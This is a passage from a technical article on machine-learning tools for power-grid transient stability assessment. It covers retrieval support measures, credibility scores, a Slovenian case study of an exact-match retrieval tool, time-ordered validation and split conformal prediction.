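To measure this support, a tool has to look at the cases behind a particular answer. Suppose it retrieves three stored states at distances 1, 2 and 3, with clearing times of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30 seconds. With a = 1 in the retrieval formula, the raw weights exp(−d) are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. Dividing by their sum, 0.553, gives final weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The weighted estimate of the clearing time is 0.219 seconds.

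Now suppose the same three outcomes come from states at distances 11, 12 and 13. In the table, dᵢ is the distance to a stored case, yᵢ its outcome, wᵢ its final weight and y the estimate.

| Measure | Definition | Distances 1, 2, 3 | Distances 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Σ wᵢ·yᵢ | 0.219 s | 0.219 s |
| Nearest distance | smallest dᵢ | 1 | 11 |
| Neighbour count | number of cases | 3 | 3 |
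| Total kernel weight | Σ exp(−a·dᵢ) | 0.553 | 0.000025 |
| Effective sample size | 1 / Σ wᵢ² | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Spread of outcomes | √( Σ wᵢ·(yᵢ − y)² ) | 0.031 s | 0.031 s |

Only the nearest distance and the total weight show that the second set of cases is far away. The other measures depend on how the stored cases compare with each other or on how many there are.

*Effective sample size* shows whether a few cases dominate. With three neighbours, it is 3 if they all have equal weight and 1 if a single case has all the weight. However, it can rise as support gets worse. A query far from a cluster is at nearly the same distance from every member, so the weights even out. Distances of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 give an effective sample size of 2.98, which is higher than the 1.96 for the close neighbours.

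*Spread* measures whether the stored outcomes agree. It is useful near the boundary between secure and insecure states, where close neighbours can have quite different clearing times. With only one neighbour, the formula returns zero even though there is no other outcome to compare, so Cerar and colleagues leave the spread undefined unless there are at least two.

The *neighbour count* can't exceed 100 in their tool. On the New England archive, the tool always retrieves 100 states, however distant, so the count for a particular fault varies only with how the outcomes divide among fault locations and generators. *Total weight* combines the number of neighbours with their nearness, so it can't distinguish many distant neighbours from a few close ones. About 55 neighbours at distance 5 give the same total as one at distance 1. To tell these cases apart, an operator also has to look at the nearest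 distance.

Neither measure has a natural scale. The New England tool compares 216 quantities, and since none varies by more than one standard unit, two states picked at random are typically no more than about 21 apart (the square root of 2 × 216). The Slovenian tool compares 11,452, which raises the figure to about 151. A nearest distance of 11 could therefore be unremarkable for the New England tool but exceptionally close for the Slovenian one. Engineers have to set any threshold separately for each archive, and reset it if they add or remove measurements.

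### From support to confidence

Operators may prefer one confidence figure to five measures. William Cheetham, a researcher in case-based reasoning, developed a method for producing one in the 1990s and 2000s. Gates, Kisby and Leake (2019) describe the steps in *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*. The engineer starts with several indicators, such as the similarity of the best match or the share of close neighbours that have the proposed answer, and uses a decision tree to select those that best predict correct answers. The engineer then removes each stored case in turn, has the system solve it, and fits a curve of error against each selected indicator. Finally, the engineer converts expected error into confidence. An error below 5 percent gives a confidence between 0.75 and 1, and an error above 10 percent gives one below 0.5.

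Gates and colleagues tested whether this figure could also predict the errors of a neural network trained on the same data. They expected the network to be less reliable where the stored cases gave weak support. On three of four datasets, however, the case-based system's confidence had almost no rank correlation with the network's error.

A weighted average of four terms did better: agreement between the network's answer and the case-based one (weight 3), case-based confidence (0.25), the competence of the archive (1.5) and the network's overall accuracy (3). The last two are single figures for the whole system, so they shift every score equally and can't affect which answers rank as more reliable. Agreement has twelve times the weight of case-based confidence, so most of the improvement seems to come from comparing two independent answers, and only a little from measuring support.

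Comparing answers works only if the two methods make different mistakes. At the invented power station, the three models disagreed about the 900 MW case, which would have given an operator good reason to distrust them. But with one line out of service, they all gave the same wrong answer. Gates and colleagues also designed their method for an accurate network paired with an inaccurate case-based system, but none of their test datasets included that combination.

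An engineer can also use a confidence figure before any real problem arrives, by searching for problems that would score low. Mülâyim and Arcos did this in *Understanding Dubious Future Problems* for a robot-soccer system with 68 stored game situations. They used a genetic algorithm, which generated a population of invented situations, kept and recombined those that best combined low confidence with a moderate distance from a stored case, and changed some at random. A second search then explored the area around each situation found. Over 63 experiments, the first search found an average of 59 low-confidence situations. The second raised the average to 183, in about 56 separate regions.

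They sorted the discoveries into six patterns by comparing the system's answer with the answers of the neighbouring cases. In a "border", the neighbours are split between two answers, and the system has chosen one of them. In a "hole", the neighbours all agree with the system, but its confidence is low. In a "stranger", the neighbours all agree on one answer, but the system chooses another. Strangers turned up in every experiment and revealed a design fault that storing more cases would not necessarily have fixed. The program favoured cooperative plays so heavily that one such case could outweigh several closer cases that called for an individual play.

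Engineers could run a similar search on a grid archive and simulate the situations it finds. But Mülâyim and Arcos excluded situations with no near neighbour, because low confidence is expected there. Their map therefore ends roughly at the edge of the studied envelope. The search also can't find situations in which the system is confident but wrong.

### Credibility scores for grid models

Neural networks don't retrieve cases, so researchers who want a similar warning from them have to get it another way. An early example is Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Confidence-Aware Machine Learning Framework for Dynamic Security Assessment*. Their network classifies a state many times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. If the average prediction gives class j a probability pⱼ, the uncertainty score is the entropy:

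H = −Σ pⱼ·log pⱼ

It is zero if the network is certain and highest if it rates secure and insecure as equally likely.

The team trained the network on a 68-bus grid with its original switching configuration and tested it on 44 others. They measured performance with the F1 score, which balances missed insecure states against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The score fell below 0.8 on 13 configurations. The average uncertainty was 0.172 on those 13 and 0.154 on the other 31, and the team set the uncertainty threshold at 0.16.

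The difference is in the right direction but small. For a single prediction, using natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.154 corresponds to a confidence of about 96.4 percent, and 0.172 to about 95.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues concede that the score "might not be sensitive enough" for individual cases and recommend averaging it over sets of them. They also chose the threshold on the same 44 configurations they used to evaluate it.

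They used the score to decide when to retrain, which tolerates more error than judging a single state. With it, they selected 16 of the 44 configurations for retraining. Being selective mattered because retraining on very little data could do harm. On one configuration, retraining with 30 new states per contingency lowered the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.84. The team reported an 89 percent saving in computation, but that figure compares retraining 16 configurations with 30 new states per contingency to retraining all 44 with 100. Selection alone would save 64 percent.

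Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment*, went back to measuring distance from the training states. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how measurements normally vary together:

D(x, y) = √( (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y) )

S is the covariance matrix of the data. Suppose two standardised measurements have a correlation of 0.9. In the first state, both are one unit above average. In the second, one is a unit above and the other a unit below. Both states are 1.4 units from the centre by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5, because the two measurements usually rise and fall together.

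This could help flag the state missing from the New England archive, in which total load is normal but one generator runs at half its usual output. In that generator's own column, half output is only about 1.6 standard deviations below average, rather than five, because all the outputs vary widely with total load.

Za'ter and colleagues average the distances to the 50 nearest training states and give the operator the result as a guide to confidence. They did not check whether the network made more errors on the distant states.

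Za'ter and colleagues use a separate test for new switching configurations. It calculates each grid's singular values, an ordered list of numbers that summarises a matrix of the grid's data, and takes the root-mean-square difference between the lists. If the new configuration's average difference from all the training configurations is above 16, engineers should retrain the model. The team set that threshold by experiment, using 21 configurations that the model had trained on and only one that it had not. Most of the models they tested did far worse on that one than on the rest, so the warning was justified, but one outside case is very little evidence for where to set the threshold. Averaging over every training configuration is also questionable, because a new configuration could be almost identical to one of them and still have a high average if the others are very different. The team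 avoided that problem with operating states by averaging over only the nearest 50.

A model's prediction for a grid state may be unreliable because the archive holds nothing similar, or because the state is close to the boundary between stable and unstable. *Enhancing credibility of transient stability assessment under stochastic operation modes* (2026), from Xi'an Jiaotong University and partners in Sweden and Singapore, handles the two problems separately. The method compares the grid's responses to a fault by their values and the shapes of their curves, and treats cases that fit poorly with those around them as out of scope. For the rest, it estimates an upper bound on how far the model's error could vary and converts that bound into an index. High values mark boundary cases. Engineers simulate both groups and use the results to retrain the model.

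On a simplified provincial grid, accuracy rose from 97.58 to 98.35 percent, which removes about a third of the errors. The critical value of the index fell from 0.93 to 0.67, and the method took 36.7 percent more time. The gain comes from retraining on both groups together, so we can't tell from it how well the method recognised out-of-scope cases. The comparison uses the grid's response to a fault, so a tool that assesses a grid before any fault would have to simulate that response.

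Separating out-of-scope states from boundary states is still useful because they need different remedies. Distance from the stored cases is the natural signal for an out-of-scope state, and engineers can respond by studying new conditions. A boundary state may have many close neighbours whose outcomes disagree, which would show up as a wide spread. Adding more cases there would sharpen the boundary but leave the envelope unchanged.

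### Plotting error against answer rate

An engineer can compare support measures by drawing a *risk-coverage curve* for each one. The engineer sorts the tool's answers to test cases with known outcomes from best to worst supported, then withholds the worst-supported answers step by step. At each step, the engineer plots the average error of the remaining answers against the answer rate (the "coverage" in the name). If the measure works, the error falls as the tool answers less often.

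Suppose a tool makes four estimates, with errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 seconds. The table shows the average error with a measure that ranks the estimates perfectly and with one that ranks them backwards.

| Answer rate | Perfect ranking | Reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.040 s | 0.040 s |
| 75% | 0.020 s | 0.050 s |
| 50% | 0.015 s | 0.065 s |

Withholding answers at random would leave the expected error at 0.040 seconds at every answer rate. Dividing the area under each curve between answer rates of 50 and 100 percent by the area under this flat line gives a ratio of 0.59 for the perfect ranking and 1.28 for the reversed one. A ratio below 1 is better than chance, while a ratio above 1 means that the measure tends to withhold the more accurate answers. Cerar and colleagues calculated this ratio for seven support measures, using six answer rates from 50 to 100 percent, and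 found that no measure ranked first on both of their archives.

An average error may not be what an operator cares about most. It treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and it gives an error of 0.05 seconds the same weight at a clearing time of 0.20 seconds as at 1.50. An engineer can plot a different quantity on the vertical axis, such as the share of insecure states that the tool classifies as secure. Withheld answers also add work, since at one assessment every 30 minutes, an answer rate of 90 percent means referring about five states a day to a full simulation or a person.

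The engineer can use the curve to choose a threshold, but the resulting answer rate holds only while live states resemble the test cases. If the grid drifts, a distance threshold that withheld 10 percent of answers in testing may withhold half of them in operation. A threshold on spread might withhold none of those extra answers, since the nearest stored cases can agree with each other even when they are all far from the live state. At the invented power station, a measure could have an excellent curve on test cases between 500 and 700 MW even though nobody has checked how it ranks an answer at 900 MW.

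## What happened when a tool had to abstain on a real grid?

A tool that abstains on unfamiliar cases will look good on an archive that contains few of them. In October 2026, Cerar and colleagues published a test of one retrieval tool on two archives, the simulated New England archive and one from the working Slovenian grid. The tool could answer only from stored states in which every line had the same status as in the new case. On the New England archive, it answered all but four of 1,044,797 records, each pairing one operating state with one fault. On seven months of Slovenian states, it answered 56 percent when limited to earlier states, as it would be in a control room.

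### Where the Slovenian cases came from

The tool, intended for Slovenia's transmission operator, ELES, belongs to a research project that ran from October 2023 to September 2026. *AI-based real-time assessment of power system stability*, the University of Ljubljana's public description of the project, describes simulating many past states, storing the results, and assessing the live grid within milliseconds by finding similar past states. This works only if similar conditions recur, and the university expected operating patterns to repeat "to some extent".

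A separate paper, *Assessing the dynamic stability of the Slovenian power system* (Škrlec, Lasnik and Rudež, 2026), describes the simulator. It joins a detailed model of the Slovenian high-voltage grid to a simplified model of the grids around it. For each state, the software loads settings from the operator's control system and compares the calculated flows and voltages with measurements. If the calculated and measured values differ by more than 5 percent on average, it abandons the assessment.

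ELES attempted 5,136 states between June 2024 and January 2025, roughly one an hour. Of these, 707 ended in errors and another 36 never reached the researchers, leaving 4,393. Each state has results for up to 172 line faults, 73 on average, so the archive holds 322,823 records.

The states include the status of 907 lines, of which only 254 are in Slovenia. The others are included because a grid operator has to monitor and model the relevant parts of neighbouring grids, along with its own grid, in real time to keep its own area secure. European Union rules call this combined area the operator's *observability area*.

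Cerar and colleagues adopted three requirements. The tool had to show the stored states behind every estimate, it had to abstain if it had no compatible states, and the team had to check its support measures against actual errors. A stored state was compatible only if it matched exactly on all 907 line statuses. Including line status in the distance calculation instead would have required an arbitrary choice about how many volts or megawatts an open line is worth. Exact matching avoids that choice, and an engineer can verify afterwards that the tool applied the rule correctly.

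### How often the tool could answer

The answer rate on the Slovenian grid depends heavily on which stored states the tool may use.

| Archive | Stored states the tool may use | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| New England | All except the query | 99.9996% of records |
| Slovenia | All except the query, including later ones | 73.47% of records |
| Slovenia | Earlier ones only | 56.34% of records |
| Slovenia | Those before a fixed cutoff date | At most 0 to 2.84% of later states |

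For the last row, the team froze the library at each of nine evenly spaced dates in the seven months and counted how many later states had a match in it. The highest share was 2.84 percent. These shares are upper limits, because a matching state may have no result for the fault in question. Under this rule, an archive that engineers built once and never updated would therefore have been almost useless, even a few weeks later.

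The reason is that the 4,393 states contain 1,785 different line configurations. The most common one occurs 38 times, and more than half occur only once. Those that recur mostly do so within a short period and then disappear. The New England grid states all have the same configuration, so the rule never excluded any of them.

The share of states with an earlier match follows from these two counts. The first state in each configuration can't have a predecessor, and every later one must. With N states and G configurations, the share is

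1 − G/N = 1 − 1,785/4,393 = 59.37%

The answer rate in live use is slightly lower, at 56.34 percent, partly because some matching states lack a result for the relevant fault. The same formula shows how much depends on the definition of a match:

| What has to match | Configurations | States with an earlier match |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian lines and loads | 1 | 99.98% |
| All 907 lines | 1,785 | 59.37% |
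| All 907 lines and 165 generators | 4,281 | 2.55% |

The team tried all three definitions on the same data and chose the middle one, because the narrow one excluded nothing and the full one left almost nothing to retrieve. Each definition implies a different studied envelope, so the number of new states the archive supports depends on which one is used.

There is reason to expect the same problem outside Slovenia, even though Slovenia is a small country in a densely connected region. *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning* (Li, Drgona and colleagues, 2023) examined one day of half-hourly data from a utility in the eastern United States. On a grid of about 17,000 lines, it counted 137 changes of line status, or about three per half hour, and more than 300 generator start-ups and shutdowns. If the line changes were spread fairly evenly over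 the day, even two consecutive snapshots would seldom match exactly.

A looser definition of "the same network" gives a very different result. In *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System*, Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had about 366 snapshots from another US utility, taken in the afternoons over six months. They grouped the snapshots by how many branches differed, rather than requiring an exact match, and found that one configuration dominated from mid-July to mid-August. They then treated the roughly 70 snapshots from those weeks as a single network. However, their model estimates voltages, and a difference that hardly affects voltages could still matter for a clearing time.

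Even the 56 percent assumes that the archive is kept up to date, because a stored state is of no use until someone has simulated its faults. Cerar and colleagues found that a delay of up to one hour makes no difference, but only because the states are an hour apart. If the simulations took longer, the most recent states would be missing. If ELES can simulate every state within the hour, it already has a full assessment of the grid as it was an hour ago. The tool would then save time on the current state but would not replace the hourly simulations, because it needs their results to keep answering.

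### Would it have caught the dangerous states?

Restricting the tool to earlier states raised the mean error by only 10.0 percent on the records it could answer both with and without that restriction. The mean error on all the records it could answer from earlier states was 0.053 seconds. For this archive and this matching rule, the main drawback of the restriction was therefore that the tool could answer fewer records.

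But an operator may only need to know whether a state is safe enough to skip the full simulation. The team tested this by calling a state unsafe if any of its simulated faults had a critical clearing time below 200 milliseconds. They took this threshold from Pertl, Weckesser and colleagues (2017), who reason in *A Decision Support Tool for Transient Stability Preventive Control* that protection equipment can be expected to clear a fault within that time. A state labeled unsafe may well survive a fault if the relays are faster.

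The tool referred a state to simulation if its lowest estimate was below 200 milliseconds or if any fault had no estimate. It referred 81.27 percent of all states and caught 97.52 percent of the unsafe ones. Since 62.37 percent of the states really were unsafe, even a perfect tool would have had to refer that many. Converted to numbers of states, the results are approximately:

| | Referred | Not referred | Total |
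|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2,672 | 68 | 2,740 |
| Safe | 898 | 755 | 1,653 |
| Total | 3,570 | 823 | 4,393 |

The tool would have saved 823 of 4,393 simulations. About one in twelve of the states it cleared was unsafe, which is a high proportion for states nobody would examine further. The 97.52 percent figure doesn't show this because unsafe states were so common and the tool referred most states, safe and unsafe alike.

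Abstention also raises the share of unsafe states caught, since the tool can't miss a state that it refers automatically. It had no estimates for 1,049 states, so it referred them automatically. If these were unsafe as often as the rest, about 650 of the 2,672 correct referrals and nearly 400 of the 898 unnecessary ones were made because the tool found no match, without any judgement of stability.

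The tool could use later states as well as earlier ones in these figures. If it could use only earlier states, at least 1,785 states, or 41 percent, would have no match and go straight to simulation. The referral rate would probably rise above 81 percent, and the tool would then save even less.

Cerar and colleagues also screened the states with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. This model never abstains, so the team adjusted its cutoff until it referred as many states as the retrieval tool did. The results were statistically indistinguishable, so by this test, abstaining when no configuration matched was no better at finding unsafe states than a plain estimate with a cautious cutoff.

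### Did the support measures find the bad answers?

The team compared seven support measures by the area under the risk-coverage curve, expressed as a ratio. A ratio below 1 is better than withholding answers at random. Two of the measures were not described earlier: the number of different stored states behind an answer, and compactness, which is the average similarity among the retrieved states.

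| Support measure | New England | Slovenia |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of outcomes | 0.765 | 0.882 |
| Neighbour count | 0.905 | 0.926 |
| Number of different stored states | 0.905 | 0.913 |
| Total kernel weight | 0.909 | 0.966 |
| Effective sample size | 0.957 | 0.985 |
| Nearest distance | 1.034 | 0.814 |
| Compactness | 1.047 | 0.972 |

Nearest distance was the best measure on the archive from the real Slovenian grid, but it was worse than chance on the standard simulated New England grid. An engineer who chose a measure by testing it on the simulated grid would have rejected the one that worked best on the real grid.

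The result is odd because distance tracked outcomes far better on the New England archive (a rank correlation of 0.837) than on the Slovenian one (0.141). Cerar and colleagues give this difference as one reason the measures don't transfer, but on its own it suggests that nearest distance should work better on the New England archive. However, the correlation compares pairs of stored states, while the ratio in the table reflects whether queries farther from their nearest neighbour have larger errors.

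The reversal may come from how the team generated the New England states. They multiplied each generator's and load's individual variation by the overall load factor, so heavily loaded states are more spread out. These states also have the shortest clearing times, and errors on short times are usually smaller in seconds. Ranking by nearest distance would then withhold estimates for heavily loaded states first, even though those estimates are often accurate. An operator might still want those states referred because they have the least margin, but a curve based on average error doesn't measure that benefit.

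In the Slovenian archive, a small distance to the nearest state probably means that state is from an hour or two earlier. Answers based on such states were much more accurate than the others, so distance there would roughly indicate how recent the evidence is.

Spread is the safest choice of the seven measures because it came first on one grid and second on the other. But it requires at least two stored cases, and more than a fifth of the answered Slovenian records have fewer. The team left those records out so that every measure would be compared on the same records. An operator would need another way to judge those answers, which have the least support.

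### What the matching rule blocked and what it let through

The rule is a simple way to detect unfamiliar states. If the tool has never stored a state's line configuration, it treats that state as outside the studied range. The rule's usefulness depends on whether line configuration is a good guide to how the grid will respond to a fault. The team ran several checks, and most suggested that it is not.

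The rule does not account for distance. No configuration in the Slovenian archive has more than 38 states, so the tool uses all available states, near or far.

The rule also does not account for which generators are running. The team sampled 10,697 pairs of states with matching lines, and in 98.80 percent of them, different generators were running. The median difference was 11 machines. The tool represents both a disconnected generator and a connected but idling one as zero power output, but only the idling one adds inertia and helps hold up the voltage. Inertia appears directly in the formula for critical clearing time.

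For the same fault and critical generator, clearing times differed by an average of 0.058 seconds between states with different generators running and by 0.021 seconds between states with the same generators running. Only 128 pairs of states had the same generators running, and those states were probably alike in other ways too, so generator status may not explain the whole gap. But the average difference of 0.058 seconds is about as large as the tool's mean error.

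The rule rejected many states because of lines in other countries. Of the 907 line statuses, 510 changed at some point, all of them in neighbouring systems. The 254 Slovenian statuses stayed constant for all seven months. The 1,785 configurations therefore differed only in lines outside the grid that the tool was assessing.

Distant switching can matter because it changes the flows through Slovenia. To find out whether it did, the team compared pairs of states with matching lines to pairs without them, all with about the same difference in electrical measurements.

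| Average distance (matching / non-matching pairs) | Difference in clearing time, lines match | Difference in clearing time, lines don't match |
|---|---|---|
| 24 / 26 | 0.028 s | 0.029 s |
| 36 / 38 | 0.048 s | 0.047 s |
| 47 / 48 | 0.062 s | 0.065 s |
| 58 / 60 | 0.076 s | 0.076 s |
| 78 / 102 | 0.099 s | 0.113 s |

In the first four rows, a matching configuration made almost no difference. The gap in the last row is hard to interpret because the non-matching pairs were also much further apart.

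The team then switched the filter off for three samples of 300 states. On the records that the tool could answer with the filter on or off, the mean error fell by 6 to 9 percent, and the 90th, 95th and 99th percentile errors also fell. The largest single error rose in all three samples, by 4.5 to 22 percent, and in one sample it went from 1.09 to 1.33 seconds. A maximum depends on one record, so it is weak evidence about rare errors in general. Still, the rise was consistent across samples, and a filter of this kind should prevent rare large errors.

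Line configuration may still matter, because none of these tests includes a change to a Slovenian line, which is the change most likely to affect a Slovenian generator. At the invented power station, losing one of two lines cut the critical clearing time by more than a quarter. The study doesn't show how a tool without the filter would handle such a case. It also doesn't show how accurate the tool would be on the states the filter rejected, because the comparison covered only records with an answer under both settings.

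Surprisingly, the archive contains no Slovenian line changes. At the rate Li and colleagues observed in the United States, 254 lines would together have about two status changes a day. Some changes may have occurred in states that never reached the archive, since unexpected configurations caused some of the 707 failed simulations. If so, the archive is missing some of the most unusual states, and the answer rates are higher than they would be across all the states the grid was in.

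A graded rule might ignore trivial switching but still reject states with important changes. European Union rules already define an *influence factor* for equipment outside an operator's area as the largest change in flow or voltage that its loss would cause. An engineer could require a match only on lines with a high factor, but would first have to check that the factor also predicts changes in clearing time. For anomaly detection, Li and colleagues tried a method that weighs a switching change by its effect on power flows. It worked on new configurations, whereas general-purpose detectors raised false alarms. Cerar and colleagues mention learned weights and graph neural networks as other options for retrieval but tested neither.

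### Retrieval against gradient boosting

On the New England archive, retrieval was less accurate than models that always respond, which makes abstention harder to justify. Its mean error was 1.2 times that of gradient boosting and 3.9 times that of the best tree ensemble. On the Slovenian archive, the comparison depends on which states the models can be trained on.

| States excluded | Records compared | Retrieval error | Gradient boosting error |
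|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of states at a time | 71.40% | 0.051 s | about 0.055 s |
| All later states (retrieval only) | 56.34% | 0.0530 s | 0.0555 s |
| All states within three hours, before or after | 41.14% | 0.0895 s | 0.0598 s |

(Each row covers different records, so the errors are comparable across a row but not down a column.)

In the first row, retrieval's error is 7.7 percent lower than gradient boosting's. The difference is 0.0043 seconds, less than half the 0.01-second step in which the simulations recorded clearing times. It comes from typical cases, where the median error is 0.010 seconds for retrieval and 0.023 seconds for gradient boosting. The two are about equal for the worst 1 percent of errors, and gradient boosting has the smaller maximum error.

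Comparing retrieval with the tree ensembles that the team tested on Slovenian data makes retrieval look much better than it is. Retrieval had half their error, but they were weak baselines. Extra trees, one of the ensembles, had a mean error of 0.102 seconds, higher than the 0.091 seconds from using the median clearing time for each fault location. The team had limited the number of measurements available to the ensembles at each split to keep the computation manageable with 12,524 columns.

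The second row is closest to live use. Retrieval keeps a small lead there, even though gradient boosting had an unfair advantage. The team did not retrain gradient boosting, so it had learned from states recorded after the query.

In the third row the order reverses. Without states from the surrounding three hours, retrieval's error on the same records rose by 76.7 percent. The team retrained gradient boosting under the same exclusion, which removed about three quarters of its training records, and its error rose by 8.6 percent. This test is harsher than live use, since a control room would have the previous hours' results, but it shows how much retrieval depends on them. Retrieval's error in this test, 0.0895 seconds, is close to the 0.091 of the location median, which ignores the state of the grid, although the two figures come from different sets of records.

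Widening the exclusion to 6, 12, 24 or 48 hours barely changed the increase in error, but the answer rate fell from 41 percent to 2 percent. Older states therefore allowed the tool to answer more often but did little to improve its accuracy.

The retrieval formula helps to explain this. At the distances typical of the Slovenian archive, a stored state just five units further away than the nearest one gets less than a hundredth of the nearest state's weight, so the nearest state often determines the answer alone. Most of the reported error percentiles are whole hundredths of a second, which is consistent with the tool often copying one stored result. In much of the archive, then, the tool probably reports what the simulator found an hour or two earlier under nearly the same conditions.

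That suggests also comparing retrieval with a baseline that repeats the most recent simulated clearing time for each fault. The study's simple baseline was the location median, which is easier to beat when conditions change slowly. If repeating the last result were nearly as accurate as retrieval, the archive of older states would add little for an operator who already runs hourly simulations.

### Matching the test to the use

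The three Slovenian answer rates are all correct, but for different uses. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of models for tabular data, illustrates the general point with two people who have the same records of financial transactions. One wants to find fraud among past transactions and can fairly test a model on a random sample of them. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and has to test on transactions later than the training data. According to the study, a random test would overestimate performance for the second person, and a time-ordered test would underestimate it for the first.

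By the same reasoning, an answer rate of 73.47 percent applies to an engineer filling gaps in last year's record. The rate is 56.34 percent for a control room that adds new results every hour, and at most 2.84 percent for a vendor who delivers a finished archive.

Splitting data by time instead of at random can change which model scores best, as well as how well each model scores. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel use of a Canadian icebreaker from 3.88 million readings taken one second apart. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for anything worse. With a random split, two tree-based models scored 0.99 and 0.98. When trained on earlier readings and tested on later ones, they scored −0.36 and −0.10. Penalised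 linear models scored higher with the time-ordered split than with the random one, and beat both tree-based models.

A random split fails here because almost every test reading has a neighbour in the training data from a second earlier or later. The Slovenian states are an hour apart, so the same problem should be milder there, but in the random five-way split at least 99.4 percent of test states still had a training state within three hours. The icebreaker result is also a reason for caution about gradient boosting's lead in the three-hour test. Cerar and colleagues did not train gradient boosting on one continuous period and test it on a later one, so nobody knows how it would perform on next season's grid.

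In a time-ordered test, a model tested early in the record has less data to learn from. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) separates the effect of training set size from that of time with a control that uses training sets of the same size but in shuffled order, so the remaining difference is due to time. A similar control for the Slovenian tool would remove stored states at random until each query had as many as it would have in live use. This would show how much of the 10.0 percent increase in error comes from having fewer stored states and how much from losing the state recorded just afterwards.

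Testing how a model handles an unfamiliar configuration requires a different split, one that keeps all states with the same configuration on the same side. The exact-match tool would answer none of the held-out cases, as its designers intended. For gradient boosting or unfiltered retrieval, the error on those cases would show what the operator risks by letting the tool answer. It would also provide the missing evidence about whether the filter refuses the right states.

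Simulated archives can't replace these tests unless they include realistic switching. The New England archive has none. *PGLearn* (2025), which presents a toolkit for creating power-grid datasets, acknowledges that the toolkit varies the network only by removing single lines or generators, whereas real operators also switch several lines together and rearrange the connections inside substations.

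### Auditing the archive first

The most practical finding of the Slovenian study is that engineers can discover most of these problems before they fit any model. Cerar and colleagues checked time-ordered availability using only the timestamps and line statuses of the states, without clearing times or retrieval. For any proposed definition of a match, an engineer can count the configurations, apply the formula 1 − G/N, and repeat the count with the library frozen at several dates. The Ljubljana project started with several years of measurements. If those included line status, a count like this could have tested the expectation that patterns repeat before anyone ran a simulation.

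The audit should also list which equipment statuses change and where that equipment is. In Slovenia, that list would have shown at once that domestic lines never changed status, that foreign lines caused every mismatch, and that 69 of the 72 Slovenian generators switched on or off during the period. The audit should include states that failed to simulate, because leaving out unusual cases can make an archive look more complete than it is. The engineer should also compare how long a state takes to simulate with how long a configuration usually lasts. If the results arrive after the configuration has changed, adding them to the archive will do little to raise the answer rate.

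Such an audit gives an upper limit on how often a tool can answer under a given rule, but a high score doesn't prove that the matches are good. The Slovenian-only definition scores 99.98 percent simply because it excludes nothing. The engineer still has to test whether states that satisfy the rule respond alike to the same fault.

Engineers can fill some of the gaps that the audit finds. Cerar and colleagues suggest using the gaps to decide what to simulate next, without waiting for a configuration to recur. Moshtagh and colleagues did something similar for voltage estimation. From about 70 real snapshots, they generated 25,000 variations in load for the one configuration they expected. Engineers could start with planned maintenance, since operators know the day before which lines will be out. A grid could then have stored cases for the next day's configuration even if it had never run that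 way. Unplanned outages would still leave the tool without a match, and operators have the least time to wait for a simulation during those outages.

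## What does a conformal interval guarantee for an unfamiliar case?

The Slovenian retrieval tool returns one clearing time for each fault. An operator would also want to know how far off that time might be, and Cerar and colleagues name conformal prediction as a possible next step. The method uses a tool's past errors to put a range around its next answer, and it guarantees how often such ranges will contain the true value. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, and for any shape of error distribution. It assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the past cases and the new one would not change their joint probability.

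If an unfamiliar case is a rare one from the same source as the calibration cases, the guarantee still holds on average across all cases, but the intervals may miss the true value much more often for cases of that kind. If the case is unfamiliar because conditions have changed since calibration, the guarantee no longer applies.

### From past errors to an interval

The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

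1. Fit the model on one set of cases.
2. Apply it to n other cases with known outcomes, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the share of failures the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
4. For a new case, report the model's estimate plus and minus q.

Suppose engineers calibrate a clearing-time tool on 99 cases and accept α = 0.1. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.02 seconds and the tool estimates 0.32 seconds for the invented power station at 600 MW, the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.34 seconds. An operator who worries only about overestimates can instead calibrate on the amount by which estimates exceed the true times, then subtract the resulting q from the new estimate to get a lower limit.

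With eight calibration cases, k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9. There is no ninth error, so the method sets q to infinity and the interval contains every possible value. Nine cases are just enough, and q is then the largest error. In general, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 for a 95 percent interval and 99 for a 99 percent one. An infinite interval is a form of abstention, because there are too few calibration cases for the reliability the user asked for.

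The proof needs only the ranks of the errors. Add the new case's error, which nobody knows yet, to the 99 calibration errors. If the cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. The interval contains the true outcome if the new error is no larger than q, which happens when its rank is 90 or lower. The probability is therefore 90/100. For any n large enough to give a finite q,

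P(new error ≤ q) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding up adds less than one to k, so the probability exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). Tied errors can raise it further. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression*, give an upper limit of 1 − α + d/(n + 1), where d is the largest number of tied errors. The Slovenian tool often copies a stored result that the simulator recorded in steps of 0.01 seconds, so it would produce many ties and its intervals might cover more than the user requested. (The new case's rank can also serve as a p-value in a test for unfamiliar cases.)

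The proof does not require the model to be accurate. A poor model's large errors make its intervals wide, but they contain the outcome as often as a good model's narrow ones.

The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. They draw only one, and by chance it may contain too many easy cases. If the cases are independent, the true coverage of an interval calibrated on 99 of them has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so roughly one such tool in six would cover less than 87 percent of new cases.

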